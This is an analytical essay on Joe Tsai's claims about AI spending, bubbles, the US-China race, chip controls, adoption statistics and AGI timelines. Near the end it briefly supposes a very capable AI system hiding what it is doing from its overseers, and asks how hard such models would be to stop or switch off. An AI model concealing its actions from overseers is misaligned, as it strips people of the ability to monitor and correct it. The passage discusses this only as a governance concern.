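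Two months later Wu said Alibaba might lower both the target and its capital spending. 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) attributes this to chip controls rather than weak demand. According to 饶, Wu expects the heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow after that. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) interprets his remarks to mean the heaviest period was already passing, but other Chinese reports of the same call agree with 饶.

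### "There is no bubble"

American spending had grown enormously since Tsai's warning by the time he spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 4 February 2026. He said each hyperscaler had raised its annual investment from $60–80 billion to $120–150 billion. He again called the increase "astounding", but this time he concluded that "there is no bubble" (Khan, 2026, *There is no AI bubble, Alibaba Group chairman says*).

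His first reason was that people still believed in the scaling law, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. He also expected much of the new investment to go into inference. Reasoning models use more computing power on each request, so the need for chips continues long after training. Video and image generation also need many GPUs. Tsai thought these trends were unlikely to reverse.

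According to the World Governments Summit (2026), Tsai said there was no bubble "if these models operate on the current path of trajectory". He also said he would hate to be the chief financial officer of one of the big spenders, because such officers have to explain the return on investment to shareholders and "they can't do that". He was unsure whether consumers would pay enough in monthly subscriptions to make a business of it.

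Tsai's Dubai remarks are partly consistent with what he had said in Hong Kong. In Hong Kong he had worried mostly about newcomers with no customers, while in Dubai he was talking about hyperscalers and model companies, which can use many of the machines themselves. He did not take back his criticism of building on spec.

Tsai changed his mind about demand. In March 2025 he objected that people were investing ahead of the demand they could see. In Dubai he described the same behavior, saying, "People are investing, anticipating future demand," but he took it as a reason not to worry because he had become more confident in that demand. His reliance on the scaling law is also in tension with his praise a year earlier for DeepSeek, which he credited with showing that developers could do without brute-force training. His best answer is inference, because models that cost little to train can still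 need a great many chips once millions of people use them.

There were good reasons to expect more demand by then, as reasoning models and agents were using far more computing than chatbots had. But Alibaba itself was now spending ahead of demand, and its free cash flow was negative for the year. That would make it hard for its chairman to tell investors there was a bubble.

### The $50 trillion market

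At VivaTech in Paris in June 2026, Tsai said the total market for AI could reach $50 trillion. World economic output is more than $100 trillion a year, and he said at least half of it is about "human productivity and human intelligence". He said this was why Alibaba was "all in", Ye reported. According to 陈, Tsai gave the same figure in Turin but applied it only to the productivity of knowledge workers, a much smaller group than he had counted in Paris.

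Either way, the figure measures the value of work that people do, and AI companies will collect only part of it. If a model does a $1,000 job for $50, the seller gets $50 and the customer saves the other $950. If models become cheap and interchangeable, as Tsai himself predicts, the sellers' share will be small. He suggested in Paris that companies that only make models might not keep the value they currently attract.

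A small share could still be enough. In Turin, Tsai estimated that American hyperscalers would invest about $1 trillion in 2026, which is 2% of $50 trillion. But this calculation doesn't show when the revenue will arrive, and a company with interest to pay and aging chips can't wait indefinitely. Tsai also said that AI is much better at saving people time than at helping them spend it. This suggests that employers are the most likely customers and supports his doubts about consumer subscriptions.

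### The evidence up to December 2026

Spending has continued to rise. The table compares the budgets DatacenterDynamics (2025) listed on the day of Tsai's warning with the plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Microsoft's earlier figure is for its financial year ending in June 2025.

| Company | Planned for 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $100 billion | about $220 billion |
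| Alphabet | $75 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | up to $145 billion |

The 2026 plans add up to about $740 billion. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a similar total, $745 billion, in July. Tsai's figure of $1 trillion is well above both.

These companies have also committed to spending much more in later years. By the end of October, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future spending by the four companies and Oracle, as IT之家 reported. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-center leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. The count includes spending unrelated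 to data centers, such as payments for content, and the companies don't all report their commitments in the same way.

When Meta signs a lease before a building opens, the developer has an uptake agreement and isn't building on spec, so in that respect Tsai's warning doesn't apply. The lease also moves the risk to Meta, which will owe the rent even if it no longer needs the space. Free cash flow has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, which are among the most profitable companies in the world, and it did so earlier at Oracle. Oracle now plans to have suppliers finance some projects and customers pay in advance, so it has less of its own money at stake at the start.

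There is little sign so far of American data centers standing empty. Shortly before Tsai's warning, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled projects with about 200 megawatts of capacity, but Microsoft kept its budget and has since doubled it. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and expensive short-term computing contracts suggest that capacity was scarce. Tsai, speaking in Hong Kong, named no projects, so nobody can check whether the ones he had in mind found customers.

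The clearest evidence of idle machines came from China. The day after Tsai's talk, *MIT Technology Review* published *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, which cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Many of the builders had rushed in with little experience of AI and no certain customers, much as he had described. By late 2026 Alibaba, at least, was reporting strong demand and said that AI laboratories, carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies were all using more of its cloud, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*. That demand may not extend to the older centers, which may have the wrong chips or be in the wrong place.

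There could be a bubble even if no data centers are empty today. Companies are signing decades-long leases to house chips that may be out of date within a few years, based on forecasts that nobody can yet check. Chatham House described another risk in *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). Airbnb's chief executive had said that his company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. If enough customers did the same, American model companies might not earn the revenue that their data centers require. A switch to Qwen could bankrupt a model company that had agreed to pay for data centers, even if they stayed busy running cheaper models.

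On the other side, customers already pay large and fast-growing sums for AI, and most of the money for new data centers comes from companies with big profits from other businesses. These companies can survive a few bad years, unlike a fund that has borrowed to put up a single building. If they have built too early, growing demand may fill the space before the losses become serious. Alibaba and Oracle both expect positive free cash flow in 2028, but they will need enough customers by then to achieve it.

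## What it means to win an AI race, and what chip controls do

Tsai also thought American companies were putting too much of their money into computing. In September 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that America must win the AI race. He was speaking at the All-In Summit, the annual conference of a business podcast he co-hosted. Tsai replied there that the United States should put a lot of resources into getting people to use AI instead of just pouring money into computing.

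### The exchange with David Sacks

In All-In Podcast's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI's Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*, Sacks argued that each country puts its own survival first because no higher authority can rescue it. A country survives by being powerful, and it measures its power by the gap between itself and the next most powerful country. Trade can make both sides richer, but he saw power as zero-sum to some degree, so China's gain in power is America's loss. Since AI adds to power, he wanted the United States to lead in it. He bore China no resentment and said he would want China to lead if he were Chinese.

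Earlier in the conversation, Tsai called China a peaceful nation that had not started a war in 30 or 40 years. That doesn't answer Sacks, whose argument is about what a powerful China could do, whatever it intends now.

Tsai replied that "there's no such thing as winning the race", since one model leads one week and another overtakes it the next. He also doubted that AI models have network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join. Alibaba's marketplaces have them, because sellers attract buyers and buyers attract sellers, which makes it hard for a newcomer to get started. Without a similar effect in AI, no company would take the whole market. Tsai defined the winner in AI as whoever "can adopt it faster". He said open models, especially small ones, helped with adoption, and mentioned Alibaba's models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters for phones and laptops.

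Sacks and Tsai were partly answering different questions. Sacks wanted to know which country would be stronger, and Tsai wanted to know which would benefit more from AI. But a country that uses AI in all its factories and laboratories gets richer and can then afford a stronger military, so Sacks could accept Tsai's definition and still want America to adopt AI faster than China.

Tsai went further in the March 2026 interview that Stanford Graduate School of Business published, saying that companies race each other in AI but countries shouldn't. He compared AI to water and air and asked his audience to imagine one country denying another something essential to life. As an example, he said everybody should have AI tools that detect pancreatic cancer early.

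He made one exception, for military AI. He understood the view that whichever country develops it faster will have supremacy, and he suggested limiting the competition "to the military field". That limit would be hard to keep, and for Sacks the exception would cover nearly everything that matters. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an army, and the same chips can run both jobs.

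Tsai also told the Stanford students that a really good foundation model had turned out to be "really, really important in the AI race" among companies. He was giving models more weight than he had at the summit, though not quite contradicting himself, since a really good model need not be the strongest.

### Whether a lead can compound

When Tsai said the lead kept changing, he was talking about companies. If Google overtakes OpenAI and Anthropic overtakes Google, the lead changes twice but stays in the United States. Tsai had said in 2024 that China was two years behind.

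Even without network effects, a lead could also become harder to close if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's models become good enough to double the speed of the leader's research. In the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The follower then reaches the point where its own research doubles in speed. It is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. If better models keep speeding up research, that gap keeps growing.

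There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

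METR studied only one company, and that company's competitors may be getting the same help. Followers can also still copy published methods, as they did with DeepSeek's. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out after METR's assessment, still competes with Claude Opus 5.5 on some coding work. So nobody has shown that a lead is now permanent. But Tsai's argument at the summit considered only network effects, and it gives no reason to rule out a similar result from faster research.

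### Counting the firms that use AI

To show that China was adopting AI quickly, Tsai cited an unnamed survey in which only 8% of Chinese firms had used AI in their business the year before. He said the figure was now approaching half. The consultancy Accenture had published a similar figure that July, finding that 46% of 163 Chinese firms were using generative AI across their functions and processes. If that was Tsai's source, he left out its finding that only 9% of the firms were getting significant value from AI in productivity, revenue or profit (Zhang, 2025, *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*).

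The home appliance maker Midea, one of Accenture's success stories, used more than 68 AI agents in 2024 and saved 160 million yuan, or about 0.04% of its revenue.

In 2024, the software company SAS commissioned a survey of 1,600 decision-makers around the world that asked firms in China and the United States the same question. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* reports that 83% of the Chinese firms had adopted generative AI, compared with 65% of the American ones. But 24% of the American firms had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese ones.

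Other surveys also show that reported AI use depends heavily on the question asked. In a poll by the accountants' body CPA Australia, 92% of mainland Chinese respondents said their firms used AI tools, up from 72% a year earlier (Huanqiu, 2025). The respondents were 244 finance professionals, more than half of them at firms with over 1,000 employees. The worldwide survey behind McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* counts a firm as a user if it has adopted AI in even one business function.

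| Survey | Firms in | Use AI | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, 2024 | China | 83% | 19% have fully implemented it |
| SAS, 2024 | United States | 65% | 24% have fully implemented it |
| Accenture, 2025 | China | 46% | 9% gain significant value |
| CPA Australia, 2025 | Mainland China | 92% | 21% use it in all processes |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Worldwide | 88% | 7% have fully scaled it |

SAS's 83% is for 2024, when Tsai's survey apparently found 8%. Both numbers can be right only if the surveys defined AI use very differently or sampled very different firms. Tsai's "half" therefore can't show that China is ahead of America. The SAS figures suggest that more Chinese than American firms had tried generative AI, but slightly more American firms had fully implemented it. Tsai told the Stanford students that the winner is the society where most people use AI and benefit from it, so stricter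 measures, such as full implementation, are closer to what he says he cares about.

The Chinese government shares his emphasis on adoption. Tsai told the summit about its new "AI Plus" policy, which aims for 90% penetration of AI agents and devices by 2030. The policy also has an interim target of 70% for 2027. Both targets measure how widely people use the technology, so a country could meet them with millions of AI phones whose owners gain very little.

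Fast adoption may also eliminate jobs. Tsai said there was little talk in China of AI replacing workers, but plenty of anxiety about work, with youth unemployment at 18%. In the same conversation, he said Alibaba needed to hire fewer people because of AI, which he estimated was writing about 30% of the company's code.

### From stockpiles to "scraping"

Adoption needs chips too, because every answer a model gives takes computing power. Tsai has been discussing US export controls since shortly after he became chairman. Alibaba blamed them when it canceled the spin-off of its cloud business in November 2023. In April 2024 he talked about them on a podcast with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The fund owned almost 2% of Alibaba, according to the firm's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024).

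Tsai told Tangen that the controls had "definitely affected" Chinese technology companies, including his own (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). He thought they had enough chips in stock to keep training large models for another year to 18 months. In the long run, he expected China to learn to make advanced chips itself.

By October 2026 Tsai saw a benefit in the shortage. When his interviewer in Turin asked if restrictions such as the chip controls had made Chinese firms more inventive, he agreed and compared the firms to children who grow up without family money. Constantin quotes him as saying, "If you are scraping all along, that drives you."

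A shortage of chips does give a company a strong reason to get more out of each one, as DeepSeek did. But companies with plenty of chips have also found better methods. Anthropic, which wasn't short of chips in the way Chinese companies were, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Better methods also help a company more when it has more chips to use them on. Chinese companies have kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips, which they probably wouldn't do if the shortage were helping them overall.

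The controls are clearly slowing Chinese companies down. In November 2026, days after Washington tightened the rules again, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the company's next Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that cloud revenue, which had just grown by 53%, might grow by only 30% to 45% before picking up again by 2028.

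Lau also agreed with Tsai about the longer run and predicted that the controls would speed up China's own chip industry. The controls may therefore set China back several years in computing power, while American chipmakers permanently lose a large market. That trade makes more sense for the United States if a lead in AI compounds, because those years could then matter a great deal. They matter much less if Tsai is right that AI is a long race nobody wins.

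### What Washington and Beijing allow

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until recently, a Chinese company could get around the ban by renting the same chips in another country, because the rules covered shipping chips to China but not using them remotely. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

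On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting such rentals, effective immediately. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their machines, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Large data centers need a license to offer Chinese customers substantial computing power, Ganglani adds. The rule also extends licensing to advanced chips bound for data centers in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Some members of Congress want to go further, and one Senate proposal would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

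Washington licenses sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Beijing has been restricting purchases. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. It could use the H200s only for training and had to run its finished models on Chinese chips, according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*.

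The first H200s reached China in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer by then had an American license for up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In September Beijing signaled that it might allow another Nvidia chip because Chinese companies were struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Liu in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

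China's government wants to protect its own chipmakers, which need customers in order to improve. This complicates Tsai's comparison with water and air, because Beijing has been rationing the second-best chips while Washington denies China the best ones.

### Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba designs AI chips through a division called T-Head, which it plans to list in Hong Kong. In September 2026 Wu introduced the Zhenwu V900, which he called the "most powerful AI chip in China today" and said had three times the performance of its predecessor. Alibaba uses Zhenwu chips in its data centers, for itself and its cloud customers. Chan (2026) reports in *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* that the company also plans to train a model of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, at least twice the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

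Wu told investors in November that T-Head's current chips could already support the training of very large models. But he expected production to pick up only in 2027 or 2028, which he said would give Alibaba more control over how quickly it improves its models. Alibaba can apparently design good enough chips but can't yet get enough of them. The American limits on chip-making equipment are meant to cause this kind of shortage, so Tsai's 2024 prediction is coming true more slowly for production than for design.

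Running models, or inference, is easier than training them. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could handle the company's inference, and Lau thought this was especially true of its smaller models. That supports Tsai's case, since adoption depends on inference. But agents use far more computing power than chatbots, and Tencent's confidence is hard to reconcile with the shortage that was making Beijing consider more Nvidia chips.

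### Power, buildings and engineers

In a November 2025 lecture at the University of Hong Kong, Tsai repeated that adoption is the true measure of success in AI. He named three Chinese strengths: energy infrastructure, cheap data-center construction and a large supply of people with scientific and technical training (HKU Business School, *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China's Economic Growth*, 2025).

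China does have an energy advantage. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and a company can't use its chips without a power connection. Plentiful power also makes up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips, because a company can get the same amount of computing by running more chips or less efficient ones, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

American companies have still found a lot of power. Chan reports that SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in mid-2026 and aims for more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Alibaba, which is limited more by chips than by electricity, aims for 20 gigawatts only by 2032 and may lower that target because of the chip controls.

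DeepSeek is good evidence for Tsai's point about engineers. In Turin he added an argument about factories. He said China accounts for about 30% of the world's industrial output, and its factories have collected valuable production data that companies can use to train models. China also has a complete supply chain for electric cars and robots. 陈 reported that Tsai expects this to become a considerable advantage as AI moves into physical machines. Chip controls would affect this advantage less, since a robot needs motors, batteries and sensors as well as a model.

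### AGI in twenty years

At the end of the All-In conversation, Sacks asked whether people in China feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as an out-of-control superintelligence. Tsai said that government officials didn't talk about it much because they believed they could control it, perhaps better than American society could. He added that there were "some lingering fears".

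Tsai had just heard Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predict AGI in five to ten years, but he thought it was "probably twenty years from now", or around 2045. He reasoned that a "general" system would have to apply principles to situations it had never seen before.

Many forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner. By October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. His standard for AGI is no easier than Tsai's, since he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's November report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

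In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so any doubts about that estimate apply to the forecast too. Hassabis and Legg also work for a company that sells AI. But Tsai gave no calculation for his twenty-year figure, which looks much too long after the past year's progress.

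It fits his general attitude to AGI. At Stanford he said that companies should decide how much to build based on what customers will need, and that "some philosophical pursuit of AGI" was driving much of the current demand. That is sound advice for a cloud company if AGI is twenty years away, but if it is two years away, planning for it is a practical matter.

The officials' confidence needs more support than Tsai gave it. The Chinese state can order a company to withdraw a product, and it may be able to do so faster than the American government. But this power over companies doesn't help anyone tell whether a very capable system is hiding what it is doing, or stop a model whose weights people abroad have already downloaded. If a country had put AI agents into 90% of its economy, switching them off would also be very disruptive.

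Tsai has called for countries to work together on AI, but mostly to share its benefits. At the summit he suggested cooperating on medicine and biology, and later at Wuzhen he made a general call for cooperation on AI governance. In his exchange with Sacks, he didn't make what may be the best argument against a race, which is that two countries trying to beat each other to AGI will both be tempted to skimp on safety.
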